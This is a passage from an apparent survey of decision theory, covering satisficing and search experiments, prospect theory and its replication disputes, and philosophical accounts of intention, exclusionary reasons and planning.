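A seller who wants to maximise at every step faces a further difficulty, because collecting the data and working out that 80 is the best level both take effort. Before spending a day estimating the distribution of offers, the seller would have to work out whether the expected benefit is worth the time. Doing that properly also takes time, so the seller would have to decide how much time to give it, and each of these decisions requires a harder calculation than the one before.

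Savage saw a version of the problem in his own theory. In a 1967 draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined someone betting on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to know everything that follows from what they already know, so this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to account for the effort of computing. He suspected that any such amendment would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it.

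Because of the regress, nobody can reach an optimal decision by deliberating optimally about every step, including how long to deliberate. At some point people have to stop calculating and use a rule they haven't shown to be the best. But the regress doesn't refute the as-if claim. Habit, experience or evolution could have given people aspiration levels that are close to optimal, and an outside observer with better information could check whether they are. Researchers studying the optimal use of limited computation later adopted this observer's point of view.

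### How people search

Researchers cannot tell from final choices alone whether people satisfice. Someone who picks the fifth-best option on a shelf may have taken the first satisfactory one they saw, and almost any choice can be explained this way by assuming some order of search. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics Spring 2017*, gives two predictions that researchers can test if they observe the search itself. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined them all, and should be more likely to stop searching when the best option so far is better. Someone who decides in advance how many options to examine will often go back to an earlier one.

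In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) designed an experiment to observe how people search. Students chose among sums of money written out in words as additions and subtractions, so that finding the value of an option took work. Each round had 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and on average won $3.12 less per round than they could have, a shortfall of 17%. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

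In the main version, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer then paid them according to the option they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards. Students therefore had an incentive to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. They almost always switched from a lower to a higher value, as expected if people examine options one by one. For 68 of the 76 students, this pattern was clearly stronger than chance would produce.

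Caplin and colleagues then estimated a stopping threshold for each condition. With ten simple options, it was about $9.50. People mostly kept searching when their current option was worth less than the threshold and stopped when it was worth more. This rule matched about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple options and 78% with complicated ones. Random stopping would match 50%, which is an easy benchmark to beat. A fixed search time fitted the data badly, since people who found a good option early stopped early.

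They also tested the idea that students looked at every option but misjudged the values. They modelled the misjudgements as random errors, in a form equivalent to the Boltzmann rule, and fitted the size of the errors separately in each condition. For 40 complicated options, the fitted model predicted that students would miss the best one 44% of the time, but in the main version of the experiment they missed it 81% of the time. Errors that large should also have led students to switch to worse options much more often than they did. The usual noisy version of utility maximisation therefore misdescribes why students fell short here, because they chose fairly reliably among the options they had seen but had not seen the rest.

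The thresholds also bear on Stigler's interpretation. They were lower for complicated options, as they should be if harder sums raise search costs. But they rose with the number of options, from about $9.50 for ten simple ones to about $15.50 for forty, although the optimal threshold in a standard search model depends only on search costs and the distribution of values. The researchers suggest that people may carry over a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a larger selection is a reason to find out more about what is available. In the main version of the experiment, an optimal searcher would also have lowered the threshold as the two minutes ran out, because later improvements were less likely to count, but the researchers found little sign of this. The simple optimal model therefore does not fit the results, though one with a different assumption about search costs might.

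Thresholds do fall in some other settings. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) had people search for wage offers in real time under constant conditions. The best policy was to hold out for a constant wage, yet the lowest wage people would accept dropped sharply as the search went on. Simon's fourth step predicts such a drop, but people may also find waiting more unpleasant the longer it lasts, in which case a falling threshold could be the best policy for them.

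Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied how 628 German used-car dealers set prices and reported that 97% relied on some form of satisficing. Most dealers started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car had not sold after about 24 days. Two nearly identical cars in the same showroom could therefore have different prices if one had arrived earlier.

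### Are maximisers less happy?

Simon turned his maze into a short story, "The Apple", which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints. Hugo lives alone in a castle of endless rooms, a few of which contain a meal. At first he eats whatever he finds and spends about three hours a day looking for it. Then he develops a taste for white bread and ripe olives. He walks past tables that would once have satisfied him, records where he finds the best dishes, and gives each day a score. Eventually he is walking twenty or thirty miles a day while his scores decline.

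The psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues reported something like this in real people in 2002. They gave a 13-item questionnaire to more than 1,700 people in seven samples and called the high scorers maximisers. Maximisers tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression. In a 2006 study of graduating students by Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz, high scorers found jobs that paid about 20% more than other students' jobs, but felt worse about the jobs they got.

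The doubts concern what the questionnaire measures. Some items are about high standards, such as never settling for second best, while others are about flicking between television channels or finding it hard to buy a gift for a friend. Someone who agonises over gifts may be anxious or indecisive, and anxious people are less happy whatever their goals. In 2008, Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new scale that focused more directly on wanting the best. Scores on it did not correlate with life satisfaction. In 2011, Hye Bin Rim and colleagues found that the link with unhappiness came from the items on difficulty deciding and searching through alternatives, while high standards went with somewhat better well-being. In 2016, Nathan Cheek and Schwartz himself recommended measuring the goal of getting the best separately from the habit of searching widely.

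The evidence links unhappiness to laborious choosing, but it does not show that wanting the best makes people unhappy. Most of the studies are correlational, so the unhappiness may well come first. The scales also do not measure maximising in the economist's sense. In the search example, the economist's maximiser is the person who gets the most out of the search, and that person stops after five looks on average.

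### May one knowingly take less than the best?

Simon wrote in 1957 that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This leaves open whether such people fall short of the standard of rationality or whether the standard should change. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the problem with Christopher Cherniak's example of the plausible requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent. A set of 140 independent beliefs can be true or false in about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, and a very fast computer would need 20 billion years to go through them. Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency can't be a requirement for human beings, since people can't be obliged to do the impossible. Others keep it as an ideal that people can approach more or less closely, much as physicists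 begin with a world without friction. On this second view, expected utility can remain the normative standard while satisficing is good prescriptive advice.

In the 1980s, the American philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that it can be rational to choose something good enough even when a known better option could be had just as easily. His example is a person who has had a good lunch and turns down an afternoon snack. The person would enjoy the snack and isn't worried about weight, money or spoiling dinner, but feels fine without it. Slote saw nothing irrational in this. He thought people may simply be moderate in what they want for themselves, and that others ordinarily admire them for it.

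Philip Pettit replied in 1984 that such a person has a reason to accept the lesser option, because it is good enough, but no reason to prefer it to the better one. The person does have a reason to choose the better option instead, because it is better. Michael Byron argued in 1998 that settling for a good enough option is rational when it helps a person do better at some larger aim, as when someone settles for a good enough pen in order to get on with a letter. In a collection that Byron edited in 2004, James Dreier defended satisficing in ethics but not in rational choice. He argued that a person may do less good than possible because morality leaves room for other concerns, but that an overall judgement of what is best already includes every concern.

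If the person who refuses the snack values moderation for its own sake, then refusing is the better option for that person, and the example doesn't show anyone choosing the worse one. If the person doesn't value moderation, Pettit's question is hard to answer. A defender of Slote can object that if we credit people with a taste for moderation whenever they refuse something good, nobody can fail to maximise. That is a fair objection to the as-if use of utility, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to choose the worse option. Simon's own theory doesn't require such a reason, since the house seller in his appendix takes the highest offer when several above the acceptance price arrive on the same day.

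## Prospect theory (from 1979)

Simon replaced the calculation in expected utility theory with a search, while Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky kept a calculation but changed its inputs. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they set out to describe how people choose, not to advise them. They proposed that people multiply a value by a weight for each outcome and add up the results. People value changes from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth, and they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. They also treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, which is called probability weighting.

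The theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, the person simplifies the options, for example by coding each outcome as a gain or a loss, rounding numbers and dropping whatever the options have in common. In the evaluation phase, the person works out the value of each edited option and chooses the one with the highest value.

A two-stage version of the running example shows how editing can change a choice. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game began, players had to choose what they would get if they reached that stage, either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Overall, the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky stated those odds directly, 35% of people chose the chance of 3,000. In the two-stage game, 78% of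 141 people chose the 3,000 option. They apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

Prospect theory is weak on how people frame a problem. In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky still had no formal theory of framing, although they had learned a good deal about the rules that govern it. A modeller who doesn't know how someone has edited the options can't be sure what the theory predicts.

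### Values

In the later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function this form:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λx^α for a loss of x

They estimated the parameters by having 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford each spend three hours choosing between gambles and sure sums. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25. With these parameters, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a gain of $200 about 106, so the second $100 adds less than the first. A loss of $100 has a value of about −129.

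The best evidence for the reference point came from adding the same sum to every outcome. Students first considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss grew by $30, to $50, the median student wanted the possible win to grow by $62, to $112. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, so no outcome was a loss. The same $30 change now cut the smaller prize from $50 to $20, and the median student wanted only $29 more on the larger prize. A utility curve for total wealth could match these answers only if it happened to bend sharply at each student's current wealth.

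### Weights

The weighting function turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For gains, the median estimate gives these weights:

| Probability | 1% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

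The weight people give an outcome can differ from how likely they believe it is. Someone can know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight of 0.42 when valuing a bet on it. Tversky and Kahneman explained these weights by proposing that people judge probabilities by their distance from impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100%, or from 0% to 10%, therefore matters more to people than raising it from 30% to 40%. Other researchers have since attributed the same pattern to noise in how the mind represents numbers. Tversky and Kahneman warned that the weighting formula is unreliable at the extremes, because people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it.

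### The running example

The original sums were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was about a month's net income for the median family. If we set the value of $4,000 at 1, then $3,000 is worth 0.78, and the four options come out as follows:

$3,000 for sure: 1 × 0.78 = 0.78

80% chance of $4,000: 0.61 × 1 = 0.61

25% chance of $3,000: 0.29 × 0.78 = 0.23

20% chance of $4,000: 0.26 × 1 = 0.26

So the theory's probability weights let it predict both popular answers, which no utility function can do. Cutting the probability from 100% to 80% lowers the weight by 39%, while cutting it from 25% to 20% lowers the weight by only about 10%, although both cuts reduce the probability by a fifth.

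Kahneman and Tversky also offered people the same choices with losses in place of gains. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble. Between a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000, 58% chose to risk the 3,000. The formula predicts both results. They also rule out the explanation that people simply like certainty, since people avoided the certain option when it was a loss.

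The theory does less well at other probabilities, because it predicts the common ratio effect even where McGranaghan and colleagues found none.

### Why the 1992 version adds up probabilities first

The 1979 theory gave each outcome a weight based on its own probability, so the weights in a gamble with many outcomes can add up to more than 1. For example, a gamble might offer ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100. On the curve above, each prize has a weight of 0.19, so the weights add up to almost 1.9. The theory would then value the gamble above a sure $100, although the gamble can never pay more than $100. Kahneman and Tversky had dealt with such cases by assuming that people notice and discard plainly inferior options during editing, but some critics objected to this assumption.

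Tversky and Kahneman adopted a better solution from the economist John Quiggin, who had proposed it in 1982. It applies the weighting function to the chance of doing at least this well:

weight of outcome x = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of something better than x)

For the ten prizes, $100 keeps its weight of 0.19, $99 gets 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07, and so on down to $91, which gets 0.29. The weights now add up to 1, and the best and worst prizes get the largest weights. The theory treats losses the same way, starting from the worst loss. However, the new version can't explain why people sometimes do choose an inferior option when its inferiority is hard to see.

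A problem that Kahneman and Tversky adapted from Allais illustrates the method. People chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The 2,500 has a weight of 0.33. The 99% chance of winning at least 2,400 has a weight of 0.91, so the 2,400 gets 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.58, and the 1% chance of nothing gets the remaining 0.09. That small risk lowers the gamble's value to about 92% of the value of the sure sum, which 82% of people chose. The formula narrowly favours a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400, and 83% chose the chance of 2,500.

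But the median estimates give the wrong answer for Allais's original choices, which involve millions of dollars. Under these estimates, $5 million is worth about 4.1 times as much as $1 million and its 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19, so the gamble is worth about 1.49 times as much as the sure million. With these weights, the theory predicts the usual pair of answers only if $5 million is worth less than about one and a half times as much as $1 million. The students had considered gambles of at most $400, so there was little reason to expect the estimates to apply to millions.

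The 1992 version also covers bets with unknown odds, because it can attach weights directly to events. The weights don't have to add up like probabilities, so someone can give more weight to red than to black in Ellsberg's urn and still give more weight to "black or yellow" than to "red or yellow".

Tversky and Kahneman tested Allais's idea on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to an option that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Of the managers, 53% had both of these preferences and so violated the independence axiom.

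This result counts against regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In their theory, people compare what they receive with what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances, and try to avoid regret. If both options pay $25,000 when the index changes by less than 30 points, neither choice can cause regret in that case, so removing the $25,000 from both should not affect which one people choose. Quiggin's rank-dependent theory can explain the money managers' choices, but it has no reference point and can't explain why adding $70 to every outcome made such a difference.

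### The fourfold pattern

Together, the value and weighting functions predict that people avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others. The table gives one gamble from the 1992 experiment for each kind of situation, with the sure amount that the median student found as good or as bad as the gamble.

| Gamble | Average result | Median sure equivalent | Formula's prediction | Attitude to risk |
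|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 | +$77 | averse |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 | +$10 | seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | averse |

For likely gains and losses, the curved value function and the low weight affect risk-taking in the same direction. For unlikely ones, they affect it in opposite directions, and the extra weight on the small probability has the larger effect. The theory thus explains why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. To explain this, Friedman and Savage had needed a utility curve with bends in particular places.

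The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students, but their answers were noisy. When they valued the same gamble again on another day, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

### How well the findings have held up

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages the 1979 questions, adjusting only the currencies and amounts. The original result replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker. The 1979 results were therefore not specific to one time and place, but because the study reused the original questions, it does not show how far the patterns extend to other prizes and probabilities.

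Loss aversion has been more controversial. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that the evidence does not support a general rule that losses have more impact than gains. Much of it concerns people's reluctance to give up what they own or change an existing arrangement, and Gal and Rucker pointed out that inertia could produce the same behaviour. In *Acceptable Losses* (2019), Eldad Yechiam re-examined the early studies of how people value gains and losses. He concluded that people gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones, and that later writers had misreported some of the studies as evidence of loss aversion.

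Attempts to average the evidence have also produced different results. Alexander Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues reanalysed data from experiments on gambles that mix gains and losses, and arrived at 1.31.

Estimates of λ also depend on the rest of the formula. In the 1992 experiment, the median student wanted a possible win of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, which suggests that losses count about twice as much as gains. Yet the median parameter estimates from the same experiment imply that the student would want about $274. It seems safe to say that many people turn down even-chance bets unless the possible win is clearly larger than the possible loss, but there is much less support for treating 2.25 as a universal value of λ.

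### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the fourfold pattern, which looks like a set of attitudes to risk, also appears without risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it opened all the boxes and paid their total contents divided by 100. The mirror of this lottery pays exactly $22.50, so valuing it at anything else is an error, whatever the person's taste for risk.

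In the main experiment, 184 people valued both lotteries and mirrors, and the results were very similar. People overvalued mirrors in which only a few boxes contained $25 and undervalued those in which most did, and they did the reverse for losses. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though a mirror that combines losses of $10 with larger gains pays a guaranteed profit. People who deviated more in the direction of prospect theory in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

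Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the complexity of the task. Combining many amounts into a single value is hard, so people take shortcuts that produce systematic errors. In a separate study of about a million decisions in 11,000 problems, Enke and Shubatt also found that complexity makes risky choices much noisier and can create a false appearance of risk aversion.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and attributed the results to the experiment's design. Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In the full sample, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared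 with about 3% in earlier studies.

Confusion could produce the results in two ways. Some people probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and random answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Someone who values everything at about $12 will overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. That person will appear to follow prospect theory in both versions, which also creates a correlation between them. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), which summarises the team's revised comment, adds that such noise can also produce apparent loss aversion.

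Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the use of medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, enough valued the mirrors correctly to put the median at or near the right answer. But about three quarters of the wrong answers were in the direction of prospect theory, and the average deviation was significant in every task. The correlation between mirror and lottery valuations also remained. Oprea added that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules. People had to correct each error before going on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half over the questions about the payment rule.

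The averages are inconclusive because careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale much more than they move a median. Even among people with no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave incoherent answers. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea argued that careless answers are part of what the mirrors were meant to detect, since people who find a valuation hard may not try hard to work it out. This is a reasonable use of "complexity", but it weakens the conclusion about earlier research. If people were much more confused in Oprea's experiment than in earlier ones, we can't tell much from the size of their errors about how far errors explain the earlier results.

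Simple choices between two options avoid much of this problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split. Bernheim and colleagues used such choices to study risk aversion and the common ratio effect with and without risk. In one experiment, they copied Oprea's payment rule and comprehension quiz. When people chose between a plainly stated sum and one they had to work out, with no risk involved, they took the plain sum 60% of the time. Always taking the larger amount would have meant choosing the plain sum half the time. With an on-screen reminder that the task involved no risk, the share fell to 53%. In the matching choices with real risk, the share was 78% in the group that never saw the reminder and 76% in the group that saw it in the riskless tasks.

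In their main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked some participants to write down what each option would pay. In the riskless tasks that participants had described as risky, they chose the plain sum 71% of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 percentage points. In the other riskless tasks, they chose the plain sum 53% of the time, and the effect was 4 points. Mistaking riskless tasks for risky ones therefore explains most of the resemblance, at least for these two effects. That undermines the argument from mirrors, but it doesn't prove that people's risky choices are free of mistakes.

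### A preference or a mistake?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but argued that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the value function on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge brightness and temperature by comparison with what they are used to, and had not claimed that the patterns were confined to risk. They had not claimed that the patterns were rational either, and had written that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

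Wakker and Oprea disagree partly about the meaning of "preference". Wakker uses the word for revealed preference, whereas Oprea reserves it for choices that reflect the person's real interests. Oprea agrees that the patterns exist, and says researchers have long been divided over whether prospect theory describes people's tastes or their shortcuts.

The answer matters to anyone who advises people or makes decisions for them. The median student in 1992 found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the risk for $7. If the $8 reflects how much the student minds the risk, the policy is a good deal. If it comes from misunderstanding what 5% means, the student may be better off keeping the $7, and a regulator might have reason to discourage the sale. Oprea concludes that policy should not accommodate errors of this kind. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt,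 José Luis Pinto and Wakker proposed correcting for them by using prospect theory to estimate a person's probability weighting and loss aversion, then removing both to recover what the person really values. But if the student does mind the risk that much, the correction removes part of what the student wants.

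## Plans and reasons in the philosophy of action (1957 to 1998)

One student might pay $7 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $100 because they fear the loss, and another because they promised a parent they would. The same numbers can fit both students. Philosophers of action are mostly interested in the students' different reasons for acting.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those about which we can ask "Why?" in a sense that calls for a reason. Her example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm to work the pump, he pumps to fill a house's cistern, and he fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer adds a description of the same movement. The pump also clicks, but if the man hasn't noticed, he isn't making the noise intentionally, and he can reject the question of why he is making it.

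Anscombe also imagined a shopper with a list and a detective who writes down everything the shopper takes. If the shopper picks up margarine when the list has butter on it, the mistake is in what the shopper did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the shopper took margarine, the mistake is in the record. An economist who studies only purchases has the detective's record without the shopper's list, and will conclude that a shopper who took margarine by mistake prefers it.

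In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the account that most later writers either accept or argue against. On this account, a person's reason for acting consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action will help satisfy it. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that the switch will turn it on. Davidson held that such reasons cause actions, while many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it. He argued that a person can have two good reasons and act on only one. Suppose you want to see a friend in hospital and also want to miss a meeting, and either would justify the trip. If you went for your friend's sake, something has to make that true, and Davidson's answer was that this desire and the matching belief caused you to go.

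The right desire and belief can cause the right movement without making it intentional. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify exactly which causal routes make an action intentional.

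Expected utility theory is similar to this account, but it represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities. Utilities help when desires conflict, because they give each desire a strength. But if the theory is only an as-if model, its utilities can't be among the causes of an action.

### Reasons to disregard reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that some reasons are grounds for leaving other relevant considerations out of a decision, instead of weighing them all and doing what the balance favours. A friend's request or a mugger's demand for your wallet gives you a new reason to comply, which you may weigh against your reasons for refusing. A promise, or an order from someone with legitimate authority, also gives you a reason to leave out some of those reasons for refusing. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, which Moore (2023),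 in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as "a reason not to act for certain reasons".

Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, discusses Raz's example of Colin, who has promised his wife to decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. Colin has to choose between a private school and a state school. If he chooses the private school, he can't give up his job to write a book, as he longs to do. Suppose the son's interests favour the private school with a weight of 3, and the book favours the state school with a weight of 5. Without the promise, the balance of reasons favours the state school.

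If the promise excludes the book, it makes no difference how much the book matters. If the promise were instead one more weight, say 4 on the side of whatever suits the son best, the private school would win by 7 to 5, but the state school would win by 10 to 7 if the book mattered twice as much. An exclusionary reason defeats the reasons within its scope because of the kind of reason it is, whatever they weigh. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, uses this feature to explain how duties differ from ordinary reasons.

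Kiesewetter nevertheless defends weighing as an account of what people ought to do. Suppose the state school has an excellent music teacher, and Colin could send his son there because of the teacher. That choice would keep the promise, at least to the letter, and would also be supported by all his reasons taken together. The promise then restricts Colin's motives without changing which school he ought to choose. Kiesewetter argues that when a person can't satisfy both the exclusionary reason and the reason that tips the balance, the exclusionary reason must be defeated. Even if this is right, predicting what Colin will do still requires knowing about the promise.

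Philosophers also disagree about what "exclude" means. Raz meant that the excluded reasons should not motivate the person. Moore objects to relying on this meaning alone, and *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021) starts instead from the role exclusionary reasons play in justifying an action. "Exclude" could also mean that a person has grounds for not thinking about something any further. Raz rejected that meaning because people may go through excluded arguments for amusement as long as they don't act on them. But thinking takes effort, so grounds for not thinking matter a good deal in describing how people decide.

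Raz held that people's own decisions exclude reasons too, since someone who has decided treats the question as closed. Moore replied that deciding to do something doesn't make it any better. At most, the person has grounds for believing that reopening the question would be a mistake, perhaps because they had a clearer head when they decided, or because thinking it through again wouldn't be worth the effort.

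### Bratman's planning theory

The American philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around such closed questions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started with what people intend to do later, rather than with what they are doing now as Anscombe had, and treated intentions as parts of plans.

Suppose you decide on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday for a wedding. You stop asking whether to go, and would reopen the question only if something important changed. You now have to work out other things, such as how to get to the airport, and you can drop some options, such as dinner at home on Friday. A mere desire to be at the wedding would not settle whether to go. You can rationally want both the wedding and the dinner while knowing that they conflict, but you can't rationally intend to do both, because you couldn't carry out that plan.

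Intentions can also settle choices that beliefs and desires leave open. If two flights suit you equally well, you have no reason to prefer the one at nine o'clock. Once you have decided to take it, though, you have a reason to book a taxi for seven.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, used a video game to separate intending from wanting and trying. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile in each towards a target that is hard to hit. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows that the games are linked and that nobody can hit both. If both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. If the player has a 20% chance of hitting each target, playing both games raises the chance of the reward from 20% to 32%, even allowing for shutdowns, so it is sensible to play both.

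The player hits target 1 by skill, and so hits it intentionally. If the player intended to hit it, then by symmetry the player intended to hit target 2 too, while knowing that hitting both was impossible. That would be irrational in the same way as planning to attend both the wedding and the dinner, yet the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that the player wanted to hit target 1, tried to, and did so intentionally, without intending to hit it. The player may have intended only to try for each target. If intending were just wanting something enough to act on it, the player would have intended to hit each target.

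Bratman argues that the player intentionally hit target 1, not merely one of the two targets, because the player aimed at each target separately, adjusted to what it was doing, and stopped on seeing that target 1 was hit. The case would be different if the player had fired a single shot at two targets close together. Bratman also denies that the inconsistent intentions can be excused because they help to win the reward. In his view, the player needs only to try for each target, and can do that without intending to hit both.

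Bratman calls this only an indirect argument against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires, and some philosophers still think a suitable combination of beliefs and desires could play every role he gives intentions. Either way, a model of a person at a given moment needs to include what the person has already settled on doing, as well as what they now want.

### Why a limited agent needs plans

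People can hold only about four to seven items in short-term memory, according to research that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. If the trip to Lisbon involves five choices with three options each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible trips. Someone who settles the choices one by one, without reopening them, has to consider only 15 options. They may miss the best trip, since a hotel that is fine on its own may be a poor match for a late flight. But they can finish planning, and other people can rely on their decisions.

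The habit of leaving settled questions alone also offers a way out of the regress that troubled Savage, because a person with this habit doesn't have to constantly calculate whether more thought would be worthwhile. Bratman judged such habits by how well they serve people over time, so it can be reasonable to stick to a plan even when rethinking it would have led to a better result. He didn't think intending to do something foolish gives a person an ordinary reason to do it, since anyone could then justify a bad idea just by deciding to act on it.

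In the two-stage version of the running example, suppose someone prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, and so plans to take the 80% chance of $4,000 if they reach the second stage. If they get there and decide afresh, they will probably take the sure $3,000, as most people do. Seen from the start, that policy gives them a 25% chance of $3,000, the option they liked less. They can get the option they preferred by sticking to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

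An expected utility maximiser never faces this problem, because independence makes the early and late preferences agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who isn't an expected utility maximiser must either be inconsistent over time or care about more than consequences. Some take this as an argument for expected utility. A resolute chooser can accept the second alternative and say that having a good plan also matters.

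### Options without a common scale

Plans are also useful when weighing fails to produce a winner. Suppose you are choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, and after long thought you consider neither better. You might conclude that they are equally good. If they were, any improvement to one of them should decide the matter, just as a coin tips a balanced pair of scales. But if the army offered a slightly higher salary, you would probably still be undecided. In symbols, with A for the army, A⁺ for the army with the raise, and B for the priesthood:

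if A ~ B and A⁺ ≻ A, then A⁺ ≻ B; but you do not prefer A⁺ to B, so A and B were not equally good to you

This is the small-improvement argument. The encyclopedia traces the pattern to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and the philosopher Ruth Chang later made it central to the debate about incommensurable options. Chang thinks two such options can still be comparable. A terrible sculptor is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo and Mozart should be comparable too. Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others think such options can't be compared, or that "better" is too vague to settle the question.

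A simpler reply is that one career is better but you don't know which. If you can't tell which of two jars holds more coins, adding one coin to the first won't help you tell. This answers the argument about value, but it doesn't fully defend expected utility as a description of how the person chooses. Someone who maximises expected utility while unsure of the values still ranks the careers by their expected value, and a person who remains undecided after the raise doesn't appear to have such a ranking.

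One alternative is to give the person several utility functions and count an option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. Here is an example with two:

| Career | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Army officer | 10 | 4 |
| Army officer with a small raise | 11 | 5 |
| Priest | 6 | 8 |
| Army chaplain | 7 | 6 |

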